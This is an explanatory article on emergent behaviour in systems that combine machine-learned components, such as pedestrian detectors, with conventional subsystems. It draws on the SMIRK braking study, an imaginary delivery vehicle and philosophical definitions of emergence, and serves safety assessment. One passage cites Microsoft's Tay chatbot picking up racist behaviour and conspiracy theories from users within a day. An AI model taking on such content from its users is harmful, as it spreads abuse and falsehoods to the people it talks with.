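# Emergent behaviour in systems that combine machine learning with conventional subsystems

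## Learned and conventional subsystems, and how engineers assess them

Many machines now combine conventionally engineered parts with parts that got their behaviour from training on data. Engineers build a braking system, for example, to match a written specification. An image classifier is instead produced by a training process that adjusts millions of numbers until the classifier's answers agree well enough with a set of labelled pictures. Self-driving cars and many mobile robots contain both kinds of part. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that is not apparent when its subsystems are analysed separately.

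Emergent behaviour can occur even when no part is broken. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) reviews computer models that run alongside physical systems and help to control them. It attributes emergent behaviour to feedback across the integrated system, and warns that the behaviour can appear while every component stays inside the domain its engineers validated. This complicates safety engineering, because engineers usually rely heavily on what they know about a machine's parts to show that the machine is safe.

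### Parts, interfaces and requirements

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assess autonomous systems, uses "system" in its ordinary sense of interacting elements that form a whole. A subsystem (or component) is a part of a system that has its own inputs, outputs and requirements and that engineers can test on its own. An interface is the place where one subsystem passes something to another, along with the agreement about which quantities pass, in what units, how often and with how much delay. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* counts these connections as part of a system's architecture, just as it does the parts themselves.

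A requirement states what a system or subsystem must do. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes requirements from specifications. Requirements mostly describe changes the system should bring about in the world, such as stopping before it reaches a pedestrian. Specifications define how the system must behave to bring about those changes, such as how long a brake may take to reach full pressure.

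An imaginary delivery vehicle makes this concrete. It has no driver, and five of its subsystems work in a chain:

- A camera takes ten pictures a second.
- A pedestrian detector, the only learned subsystem, draws a box around each person in a picture.
- A tracker joins the boxes from successive pictures into a track, meaning an estimate of where one person is and how fast they are moving. It reports a track only after three detections in a row, so that a single stray box does not stop the vehicle.
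- A planner compares each track with the vehicle's own path and orders an emergency stop if the two would meet within two seconds.
- An emergency brake carries out the order.

Researchers have built a system much like the vehicle's, though only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes this system, a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK, and publishes the complete safety argument for its learned part. When radar detects an object ahead, conventional code calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A learned anomaly detector and some handwritten rules (for example, that pedestrians must be on the ground) can then block the braking.

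Every such system has an operating domain, the conditions in which its makers intend and permit it to work. SMIRK's is limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The delivery vehicle may drive on dry residential streets in daylight at up to 36 km/h.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The SMIRK team identified two: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged a missed pedestrian to be highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, and ghost braking to be barely controllable. An assessor cannot judge how serious an error is from the subsystem alone, because the same detector missing a pedestrian would be more dangerous in the delivery vehicle, which has no driver on board to brake.

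### Arguing from the parts to the whole

Engineers usually assess a machine like this by dividing it into subsystems. They identify the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable and write requirements that keep the system below that level. They then try to allocate a share of the risk, or a performance target, to each subsystem, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. Each team builds its subsystem and checks it against its specification. Finally, the engineers join the subsystems, test the whole system and argue that it is acceptable.

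Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one. A system can pass one while leaving the other in doubt. Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK through 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. It began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, as its top safety requirement specified, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the brakes barely slowed the car. Checking that SMIRK brakes when a collision is imminent cannot establish whether that requirement is sufficient.

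The final argument is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which smaller claims support a claim about the whole system, and tests, measurements and analyses support the smaller claims. For the delivery vehicle, the top claim might be that it will strike pedestrians no more often than some agreed rate within its operating domain. Claims about the detector, the tracker, the planner and the brake would support it. The difficult step is showing that the vehicle meets its target if every part behaves as described and the parts connect as described. The National Academies call this a major aspect of verifying and validating complex systems.

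Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing a finished system would take too long to establish very high reliability on its own. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the best available prediction is roughly an even chance that it will survive another *n* hours. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate no higher than about one in a billion hours, so testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If there are also good prior reasons to think that the design contains no faults, then on their account *n* failure-free hours support confidence in about 10*n* more. Knowledge of how the parts work is one of the main sources of those reasons, so the method is weaker without it.

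### What engineers know before integration

For the delivery vehicle, the engineers might hold the following facts on the day before they connect the parts. (The figures are invented, but they are of the kind that such teams have.)

| Subsystem | Kind | Known before integration |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Conventional | Resolution, field of view, ten pictures a second |
| Pedestrian detector | Learned | Misses the pedestrian in 1% of test pictures |
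| Tracker | Conventional | Reports a track after three detections in a row |
| Planner | Conventional | Orders a stop if the paths would meet within two seconds |
| Emergency brake | Conventional | Stops the loaded vehicle from 36 km/h within 12 metres of the order, on dry asphalt |

The entries for the brake and the detector support very different inferences, although both are numbers from tests.

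The brake's figure is part of a specification that defines the required performance for a given speed, load and surface. Stopping distance also changes smoothly with speed, so engineers can infer a good deal about braking at 30 km/h from tests at 20 and 36. Learned models do not generally behave like this. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes their output as often a poorly behaved function of the input, with many edge cases, so success on two pictures is little evidence of success on a picture that seems to lie between them.

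The detector also lacks a complete specification to test against. The National Academies ask how one would specify that there is a car in an image, and the same question applies to a pedestrian. In practice, the training examples serve as the specification. Adelard adds that this is close to unavoidable, because if engineers could write a rule that gave the right answer for every input, they could probably program that rule and do without the learned component.

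A specification by example can contain very few examples. SMIRK's detector learned to recognise pedestrians from three human figures in the simulator's catalogue: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The final verification used three other figures, including a child and a construction worker. Borg and colleagues also defined pedestrians in writing as people who are upright, so SMIRK is not designed to handle someone sitting or lying in the road.

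Learned subsystems also have requirements. The SMIRK team set six numerical performance requirements for its learned detector, including a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres and a position error of at most 50 centimetres. But a limit on the miss rate only restricts how often the detector may be wrong across a collection of pictures, not which pictures it may get wrong. The brake's specification has no such allowance and defines what the brake must do in every condition it covers.

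Conventional specifications have gaps too. In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, engineers' assumptions about the environment are often the most fault-prone part of the whole undertaking. For example, a stopping distance specified for dry asphalt doesn't cover wet leaves. Learned and conventional subsystems therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large. An engineer can read "dry asphalt", notice that it excludes leaves, and test on them, but the detector has no comparable written conditions to check.

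### Why an average error rate does not carry over

The delivery vehicle's detector must first pick up a pedestrian at least 15 metres away, because the brake needs 12 metres and the vehicle covers up to 3 more while the tracker waits for three detections. Engineers can add these distances because each conventional part has a figure that applies to the case in hand. But they cannot tell from the detector's 1% miss rate whether it will pick up a given pedestrian by 15 metres.

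How often the vehicle fails to stop depends on how that 1% of misses is distributed. At full speed the camera takes one picture per metre, so a pedestrian who comes into view at 40 metres gives the detector about 25 chances before the 15-metre mark. If misses are independent from one picture to the next, the chance of never getting three detections in a row is below one in a trillion. But the test set would also show a 1% miss rate if one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps someone carrying a large parcel, went undetected in every picture and the detector never missed anyone else. The vehicle would then fail to stop for one pedestrian in a hundred.

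Real detectors fall between these extremes, and SMIRK's results suggest that clustering can be strong. In the verification data, its detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 pictures within 50 metres, or 0.18%. In the 1,031 pictures where the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame, as people do when they enter or leave the camera's view, it also missed 165, or 16%. Since the two counts match, it seems likely that nearly all the close-range misses happened at the edge of the picture. The overall miss rate was far below the 7% limit, even though the rate in this ordinary situation was about ninety times higher.

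An error rate also depends on what the testers chose to count. Borg and colleagues scored a box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. With the anomaly detector on, most of the remaining false alarms were badly fitting boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right. The test-set figure therefore made the detector look worse than it would be in a car, whereas the average miss rate made it look better.

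Neighbouring parts also affect a component's performance. Switching on the anomaly detector cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, as intended, but it also rejected many real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2%, which was still inside the limit. Anyone who had measured the pedestrian detector alone and used the resulting 0.18% in an argument about the car would have understated the miss rate by a factor of about eighteen. Retraining causes a similar problem. According to Adelard, a change made to correct one error affects the component's behaviour across all inputs and is likely to introduce other errors.

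To illustrate the general difficulty, the National Academies compare an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems may need. The comparison is loose because a tracker can tolerate many misread images without the vehicle failing. How many it can tolerate depends on how the errors cluster, which situations produce them, and how the tracker and planner respond. Engineers who have tested each subsystem only on its own do not yet know these things. Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler subsystems that check them, though they concede that these checks often need learned perception of their own to detect the road.

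## What counts as emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that separate analysis of the subsystems does not make apparent. The delivery vehicle's engineers can work out from what they know about each subsystem that the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop for a newly detected pedestrian, but not how often it will fail to stop at all. Such a failure could count as emergent behaviour, depending on what counts as behaviour, who has to find it apparent, and how thorough the separate analysis has to be.

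### Behaviour and separate analysis

A behaviour is something the system does over time in stated conditions. Stopping late on a steep street is therefore a behaviour, but the vehicle's weight is not. The definition does not require the behaviour to be harmful.

The conditions belong in the description because a machine's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, gives the example of a key, which opens a door only if the lock matches. In Ryan's view, this property belongs to the key and the lock together, though people may describe it as an emergent behaviour of the key alone. SMIRK's collision with the running pedestrian likewise depended on the pedestrian's movements as well as on the car.

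How thoroughly the parts must be analysed is harder to settle. If engineers had not analysed them at all, everything the vehicle did would count as emergent. But if the analysis of the detector included how it would act when connected to this tracker on this street, nothing would count, because the analysis of one part would already contain the answer. The IEEE Systems Council's *Understanding Emergent Behavior in Complex Systems & System-of-Systems*, a lecture abstract on systems that use machine learning, describes complex systems as having global properties that are very difficult, if not impossible, to anticipate from complete knowledge of the components' behaviour. Nobody has complete knowledge of a learned detector, so an assessor could never check whether a behaviour met that standard. It is more practical to ask what follows from the analyses that engineers have actually done.

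### A formal statement

Suppose engineers divide a system into *n* subsystems and analyse each one on its own. Let A₁ stand for everything they have established about subsystem 1, including what it sends and receives through its interfaces, and so on up to Aₙ. Let B be a statement that the whole system behaves in a certain way in certain conditions. Then B describes an emergent behaviour, relative to those analyses, if:

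> B is true of the system, but A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ together do not imply B.

One way to show that the analyses do not imply B is to describe two possible systems that fit them, one where B is true and one where it is false. Suppose the vehicle's team finds that the detector sometimes misses people pushing wheeled bins. As such a person approaches from 40 metres away to 15 metres, the detector misses them in 8 of the 25 pictures.

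If all eight misses come first, while the person is still far off, the tracker then gets 17 detections in a row. It reports a track at about 30 metres, and the vehicle stops in time. If the detector instead misses every third picture, the tracker never gets three detections in a row, and the vehicle drives on. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so the statement "the vehicle does not brake for people pushing bins" does not follow from the team's analyses. If the statement is true, it describes an emergent behaviour.

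If the team also records the order of the misses, the failure follows directly from these fuller analyses and is no longer emergent relative to them, although the vehicle has not changed. Whether the failure counts as emergent also depends on how the system is divided into parts. A team that built and tested the detector and tracker as a single perception unit could find the failure in that unit's own tests. Ryan discusses the same difficulty and concludes that if some way of dividing a system places a property within a narrower part, the property belongs to that part. Anyone who calls a behaviour emergent therefore needs to say which subsystems and which analyses they mean.

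The formal statement also helps an assessor, who usually starts from a safety claim rather than a known behaviour. If "the vehicle always brakes for a pedestrian in its path" does not follow from the analyses, a system could fit all of them and still violate the claim, and the team cannot yet tell whether it has built such a system.

### Weak and strong emergence

A behaviour may follow logically from facts about a system's parts even if nobody has done, or could do, the calculation needed to derive it. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the best-known philosophical definition that takes this difficulty into account. Under this definition, a state of the whole system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules that govern the parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the rules one step at a time. The external conditions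 include the system's initial state and anything that later enters from outside.

Bedau's first illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, although the rules only switch stationary cells on and off. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off gliders and other debris and is still growing irregularly after 150 steps. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run it.

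For Bedau, emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found it. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to work through the steps, though it would do so faster.

This definition differs from the relative one in both directions. Someone who knew the order of the detector's misses could work out the failure with the bin without simulation, so it is not weakly emergent at the level of the detector and the tracker, but an assessor who has only the miss rate cannot predict it. Bedau's derivations also start from a complete description of the parts and of everything that enters from outside. The vehicle's engineers have the detector's millions of numbers and can run it on any picture, but they have no complete description of the streets and the people in them. They can simulate what the vehicle would do in a given scene, but they have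 to decide which scenes to try.

Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) looked for weak emergence in a practical sense, meaning behaviour that engineers find by running a model of the system. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, they studied an autonomous vessel on a search-and-rescue mission. They ran the model through planned combinations of settings and looked for regions where the system fell short of a defined measure of effectiveness.

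In a footnote, Bedau mentions a looser notion that suits assessors better. A derivation might exist that needs no simulation but takes far more steps than any human could grasp. An assessor who must approve a vehicle by a deadline cannot use such a derivation. "Imply" in the formal statement should therefore mean "imply by the methods of reasoning that the assessment uses". Those methods do not include running or simulating the assembled system, since neither is separate analysis. If they did, any behaviour that engineers had observed would automatically count as implied.

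Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would instead tighten Bedau's definition by requiring that the system's large-scale states be compressible as well as impossible to derive without simulation. States are compressible if they have enough pattern to be described more briefly than by listing every detail. This condition is sensible for a theory of flocks or gliders, but an assessor should not adopt it, because a collision that results from an unrepeatable coincidence of timings may have too little pattern to meet it.

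Strong emergence is a much more radical idea. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower-level domain. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau is more sceptical of the idea. He calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few papers, most of them about 25 years old when he wrote.

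The behaviour of a braking vehicle does not seem to require strong emergence. Its software and brakes follow rules that engineers know or can measure, and when engineers fail to predict what the vehicle does, it is because they lack facts or the prediction would take too much calculation. So even when a failure is correctly called emergent, that is no reason to think it cannot be explained.

### Definitions based on scope and on specifications

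Ryan defines emergence in terms of scope and resolution, without reference to what anyone can derive. Scope is the set of parts, and the stretch of time, that a description covers. Resolution is how finely the description distinguishes one arrangement from another. These two ideas replace "level", which many writers use when they explain emergence as something that appears at a higher level of a system. Ryan objects that this explanation is circular, because those writers also use emergent properties to tell the levels apart.

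Some properties appear in a coarse description of a set of parts but not in a fine description of the same parts. Ryan attributes this kind of emergence to a limitation of the observer, who has overlooked the property. A property is emergent in a fuller sense, which Ryan calls novel, if a set of parts has it and no smaller selection from that set does.

One of Ryan's examples is a secret-sharing scheme from cryptography, which splits a number into pieces so that any *k* of them are enough to recover it, while *k* − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. If *k* is at least two, studying each piece separately reveals nothing about the number.

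Ryan also points out that sums and averages cannot produce emergent properties, because they are the same however the parts are arranged. This helps explain the bin example, where the miss rate is an average and stays the same if the pictures are shuffled, but the tracker's rule depends on their order.

Ryan calls the smallest set of parts that has a property the "minimal macrostate", and identifying it could help in planning tests. For example, the vehicle's failure to register the person with the bin involves that person, the camera, the detector and the tracker, so a team could reproduce the failure on a bench without the planner or the brake.

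Ryan's definition is too inclusive for assessors, though. An ordinary emergency stop needs all five subsystems, so under it the stop is just as emergent as a failure to stop. Ryan accepts this, noting that engineers design almost all their systems, from clocks to aeroplanes, for specific and predictable emergent properties. But an assessor needs to separate the behaviour that engineers predicted from the rest.

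Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to this. They study groups of software agents, each with a policy π that determines what it does. A specification F is true of a policy if all the behaviour it produces is acceptable, and false otherwise. The group has an emergent property when:

> F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

Here π is the combined policy of the group and ∧ means "and". The two sides differ if every agent is acceptable alone but the group is not. They also differ if some agent is unacceptable alone but the group is acceptable, so a tracker that compensates for a poor detector would also produce emergence.

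The formula applies one specification to both the parts and the whole, which is difficult when the parts are as different as a camera and a brake. Rushby's slides *On Emergent Misbehavior* cite an observation by Black and Koopman that "collision" has no meaning for a car's brake, steering and acceleration components, so nobody can check whether a brake on its own avoids collisions.

Altmann and colleagues then give each agent its own local specification, which only approximates what the designer wants from the group. Emergence then means that the agents satisfy their local specifications while the group violates the global one. In one of their test environments, two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow gap, and each has a target on the far side. An agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the target. The team prepared each agent alone and then ran the two together.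 The learning agents could observe only their own position and that of their nearest target, so a policy that worked well alone took no account of a second agent in the gap. Across their two environments, the researchers report noticeable drops in performance and potentially safety-critical failures, whether the agents had learned their routes or planned them.

This version suits safety work well, but it relies on a global specification that accurately captures what the designer wants, which Altmann and colleagues assume exists. SMIRK's top safety requirement shows how that assumption can fail, since the car always satisfied it and still hit two pedestrians. Judged against that requirement, the collisions were not emergent. Under the relative definition, an assessor does not need a perfect requirement to ask whether the collisions followed from what the team knew about the radar, the detector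 and the brakes. Quite possibly they did, in which case they were not emergent under that definition either.

### Whether emergence depends on surprise

The word "apparent" seems to imply an observer, and some researchers have made the observer's reaction part of the definition. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère wanted to discourage loose use of the term "emergence" in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and robots. They remark that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer expects to work extra hours debugging it, whereas artificial-life researchers may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause.

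Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence has three conditions. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts. An observer who fully knows that design uses different terms to describe what the running system does. The link between the two descriptions is so far from obvious that it surprises the observer. A wall-following robot fails the test if its designer built it from two simpler behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, because anyone who knows about those can readily deduce the result. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules passed when a researcher first reported them in 1987. Ronald and colleagues suggest that the birds may no longer pass, because the technique is now common in computer graphics and has stopped surprising people.

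In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner reject surprise as a criterion for emergence because it is too subjective. They argue that a scientific property cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. If emergence required surprise, gliders in the Game of Life would be emergent only the first time someone saw them, and not even then if that person had been forewarned.

This is slightly unfair to Ronald and colleagues, whose observer knows the design in full. They say that humans are easily surprised, and they judge emergence by how hard it is to make the surprise fade by connecting the design with the result. Still, they concede much of the criticism in their verdict on flocking, because the steering rules and the flock's motion are the same as in 1987 and only the audience has changed.

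Stepney and colleagues instead define emergence by novelty. A system has emergent properties if people need different concepts to describe the whole than they use for the parts. Under this definition, a glider stays emergent however many people have seen one. Computer memory also qualifies, and Stepney and colleagues list it as an emergent property of logic gates connected in feedback loops. For an assessor, this definition has the same drawback as Ryan's, because engineers design memory deliberately and know in advance what it will do.

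Rushby agrees with Ronald and colleagues that emergence depends on what people know, but he ties it to people's theories and models rather than their feelings. In his example, traffic jams look emergent to someone whose model covers only individual cars on an open road. That person can explain the jams by adding the rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and so have to brake. More sophisticated models also predict "phantom" jams, which travel along a road as standing waves. Rushby argues that qualities are emergent until someone learns to explain them, and then they become "resultant", meaning straightforward consequences of the parts. He suspects that the idea of emergence is "more glitter than substance". He thinks most failures that engineers call emergent are probably just unexpected, though in complicated systems it may still help to treat them as different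 in kind.

Bedau (2008) argues in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* that weak emergence reflects a real and particularly complex pattern of small-scale causes, which would exist whether or not anyone tried to explain it. He is responding to the charge that people call things emergent only because they don't know of better explanations.

Bedau and Rushby may both be right about different cases. Quite possibly, no theory will ever offer a shortcut for predicting some patterns in the Game of Life, but one more column in a test report would have made the vehicle's failure with the bin predictable. The vehicle is equally dangerous in either kind of case, and an assessor will rarely know which kind applies, because proving that no shorter derivation exists is a hard mathematical problem.

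Rushby's view is the most useful for an assessor, as long as "theories" means the written analyses and the stated methods for combining them. Two assessors with the same documents should then reach the same answer, whereas a test based on surprise could give different answers for a novice and an experienced assessor. Chalmers mentions an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. Staff who have run it for years expect this, but if the figure does not follow from what they know about the separate parts, the overload is still emergent relative to that knowledge. The same reasoning answers the objection about gliders, since seeing one does not change what follows from an analysis of single cells.

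Ronald and colleagues come close to this position. They discuss Peter Cariani's earlier definition of emergence as a deviation of a system's behaviour from an observer's model of it. They note that a researcher who accepted this definition would want to write down expectations before the experiment. In a safety assessment, the subsystem analyses and the predictions engineers draw from them can serve as that record.

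A drawback of the relative definition is that careless analysis makes more behaviour count as emergent. If SMIRK's team had reported only an overall miss rate, and not the cluster of misses at the edge of the picture, it could have called the resulting failures emergent when the fault lay in its own testing. An assessor should therefore also ask whether a reasonable analysis of one subsystem would have revealed the supposedly emergent behaviour.

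Calling a behaviour emergent should not excuse anyone from further work. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, compare a mail cart that follows painted lines with an imaginary robot that learns to clear litter through simulated evolution. The cart's designer can predict its behaviour from geometry and experience. The litter robot picks up 72% of the items it finds, but its designer cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper recommend a stringent review of the testing for any technology diagnosed as emergent before anyone approves it for manufacture.

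### Other meanings of "emergent"

AI researchers also use the word "emergent" in other senses. Those who study language models often call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They are comparing models of different sizes rather than a system with its parts. Ronald and Sipper call neural-network classifiers emergent because nobody can fully explain why such networks cope so well with unfamiliar inputs. This sense also differs from the one used here, because the ability belongs to a single subsystem and engineers can test for it there.

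Both senses can apply to the same machine. Suppose the delivery company installs a larger detector, which turns out to recognise people in advertisements on the sides of buses. Tests of the detector alone could reveal this ability. Whether the vehicle brakes for passing buses also depends on the tracker and the planner, and such braking could be emergent in the sense used here.

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, use "emergent behavior risk" to mean the risk from new behaviour that a system acquires after deployment, through continual learning or self-organisation. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users and picked up racist behaviour and conspiracy theories within 24 hours. They expect the danger to vary with the task. A program that only picks out names in a text has few possible outputs,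 so new behaviour can do less harm there than in a chatbot.

Learning after deployment is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the relative sense. The delivery vehicle's detector never changes after installation, yet the failure with the bin still happens. Conversely, a detector that kept learning might get worse at recognising cyclists, but engineers could discover this by testing the updated detector on its own. Continual learning makes old analyses go out of date, which is a serious problem, but repeating the analysis may solve it. Self-organisation is closer to the sense used here. Tan and colleagues include new behaviour that arises when separate systems, such as autonomous cars and drones, interact, and add that some swarming may appear only once enough of them are in use.

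Broadly defined, an emergent property is any property of a whole that its parts lack. Chalmers rejects this definition because even filing cabinets and decks of cards have such properties. But it has some appeal for systems engineers, who build a system precisely to get an effect that no single part could produce. In this sense the delivery vehicle's intended function is emergent, because no camera or brake can deliver a parcel. Its ability to stop within 15 metres is also emergent, even though the engineers worked it out by adding two distances. An assessor who reads in a design document that a vehicle has "emergent properties" should find out whether the writer means anything more than this.

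## The upper and lower bounds of emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviours differ in how much people knew about them beforehand. At the upper bound, nobody foresaw the behaviour before the system went into service. At the lower bound, engineers know the behaviour occurs but find it hard to predict by analysing the components. Many cases lie between the two.

The delivery vehicle's missed stops are at the lower bound. Suppose its team has watched the vehicle hit a dummy on a test track because the detector missed the dummy in many consecutive images. The team now knows that this happens, but it cannot calculate how often it will happen on the road, because the detector's 1% miss rate does not measure how the misses cluster.

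For an example at the upper bound, suppose the tracker estimates how far away people are from where their feet appear in the picture, since feet lower in the picture belong to someone closer. This works while the camera is level. In the vehicle's first week of service, its front wheels ride up a speed bump and tilt the camera upwards by three degrees. The tilt moves the feet of a woman standing on the pavement 10 metres ahead towards the bottom of the picture. With the camera 1.5 metres above the road, the tracker now places her about 7 metres away. It also places her closer to the vehicle's path, because the same position in the picture means a smaller sideways distance for someone nearer. Over a few pictures she seems to run towards the road. The planner triggers an emergency stop, and a cyclist rides into the back of the vehicle. The team had tested the complete vehicle only on a flat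 track, and nobody had foreseen this failure.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* distinguishes emergent behaviour from out-of-distribution events, in which a learned part receives an input unlike its training data. At the speed bump, no part broke and the detector had been trained on thousands of similar pictures, so a monitor for unfamiliar pictures would probably have given no warning.

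### What the bounds measure

The upper and lower bounds are qualitative and describe how little people knew about a behaviour in advance, regardless of the harm it causes. At the upper bound, they knew nothing about it. At the lower bound, they know as much as they can without being able to derive it from the subsystem results, at which point it would no longer count as emergent. The stop at the speed bump would still have been upper-bound emergent behaviour if no cyclist had been following and it had delayed the vehicle by only a few seconds. The missed stops are much more dangerous, although the team knows about them.

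Some published definitions cover only part of the range. The US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) defines emergent behaviour as "unexpected patterns, actions, or behaviors" that arise when simple components interact. A tester who took this literally would stop calling the missed stops emergent once the team expected them, even though they would be no easier to predict. Daniel Trusilo's definition, in a 2022 article for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, covers both ends of the range. He defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from interactions between parts and that nobody can easily predict or extrapolate from the parts.

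Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety of automated driving, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that help to fill in the middle of the range. Under ontological uncertainty, people are completely ignorant of something relevant and don't know that they are. Under scenario uncertainty, they can describe a plausible situation but have no statistics about it. Under statistical uncertainty, they can attach probabilities. The team was in a state of ontological uncertainty about the speed bump until the crash. If an engineer had asked at a design meeting what a tilted camera would do, the team would have had scenario uncertainty instead, and a count of stops over several thousand bumps would make the uncertainty statistical. (Burton and McDermid's terms also apply to ignorance about a single subsystem, which need not involve emergence.)

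In practice, a behaviour counts as foreseen if someone recorded it in the documents that the assessor sees, such as the list of hazards, because an assessor cannot check that nobody foresaw it. The entry also has to be specific enough to act on. SMIRK's developers listed ghost braking as a hazard. If the delivery vehicle's team had done the same, it would in one sense have foreseen the stop at the speed bump, but an entry saying "the vehicle may brake unnecessarily" gives nobody a reason to try speed bumps. A reasonable test is whether an engineer who read the entry could have set up a trial that was likely to show the behaviour.

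### Foresight and calculation

The two bounds combine a question about foresight with a question about calculation. Did anyone foresee this kind of behaviour? And can engineers calculate whether, when or how strongly it will occur from what they know about the separate subsystems? The answers can differ, which gives four combinations:

| | Calculable from subsystem results | Not calculable from subsystem results |
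|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Not emergent: the vehicle hits someone who steps out 10 metres ahead | Lower bound: the vehicle fails to stop because the detector's misses cluster |
| Not foreseen | Overlooked: the vehicle creeps towards a pedestrian instead of stopping | Upper bound: the vehicle brakes for a bystander at a speed bump |

Some aspects of a behaviour can be calculated when others cannot. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, describe a seat reservation system that runs two kinds of program. One kind reserves exclusive use of the payment records and then of the seating plan, and the other reserves them in the opposite order. Either kind runs for ever without trouble on its own. When both run together, they sometimes deadlock: a program of one kind holds the payment records while a program of the other kind holds the seating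 plan, and each waits permanently for the other. Anyone who knows the order in which each program makes its reservations can work out that a deadlock is possible, but its timing cannot always be calculated. If two programs make the same request at exactly the same moment, Kopetz and colleagues consider it unpredictable, even in theory, which one the hardware will serve first.

Sometimes the overall result is easier to predict than the details. Trusilo gives the example of a drone swarm, where individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable. An assessor should therefore ask about the quantity the safety claim depends on. The delivery vehicle's top claim concerns how often it strikes pedestrians, so the team needs to know the rate of missed stops but doesn't need to predict when each one will happen.

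A behaviour that is foreseen and calculable isn't emergent, even if it is unwelcome. Suppose a man steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of the vehicle, which is travelling at 36 km/h. The vehicle covers up to 3 metres while the tracker collects three detections, which leaves 7 metres for braking, but it needs 12 to stop. If it slows at a steady rate, it reaches him at 36 × √(1 − 7/12), or about 23 km/h. The team can do this calculation before building anything and decide whether 36 km/h is too fast for streets with parked vans.

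The team could not calculate either the clustered misses or the stop at the speed bump, for different reasons. It knew that it lacked the order of the misses, but it would have had to collect that order for every kind of pedestrian and street. For the stop, the team didn't know that a fact was missing. Its subsystem results didn't include how far the camera tilts on a bump, so even a perfect reasoner with only those results could not have derived the stop.

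The awkward case is a behaviour that nobody foresaw although the subsystem results implied it. Suppose that, in an early version of the planner, an order to stop lasts only while the vehicle and the pedestrian would meet within two seconds. At 10 metres a second, the planner first orders a stop when a pedestrian is 20 metres away. After 6.7 metres of steady braking, the vehicle has slowed to 6.7 metres a second and the pedestrian is 13.3 metres away, so they would again meet in two seconds. When the vehicle slows further, the planner cancels the order. The vehicle rolls on until the meeting is less than two seconds away, brakes briefly, and rolls on again. It creeps towards the pedestrian instead of stopping 8 metres short. The planner and brake teams could have worked this out from the planner's rule and the brake's stopping distance, but they never compared the two.

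*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), an essay on combining learned models, describes interactions that people missed even though they should have been obvious from the components' specifications. In the standard example, a telephone's call-forwarding feature is supposed to send a call to a busy line elsewhere, while its call-waiting feature is supposed to offer the call to the person already talking. Separate teams built the two features, and each worked in its own tests. The essay attributes most such cases to wrong assumptions about the environment and the other components. It calls all of them emergent, but under the relative definition the creeping vehicle's behaviour isn't emergent, because the engineers' analyses already implied it, even though the engineers didn't draw that conclusion.

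A behaviour can also go unforeseen because developers skipped an obvious check of one subsystem, such as testing the detector on small children. The resulting failure is technically upper-bound emergent behaviour, but an assessor should treat it as a gap in component testing.

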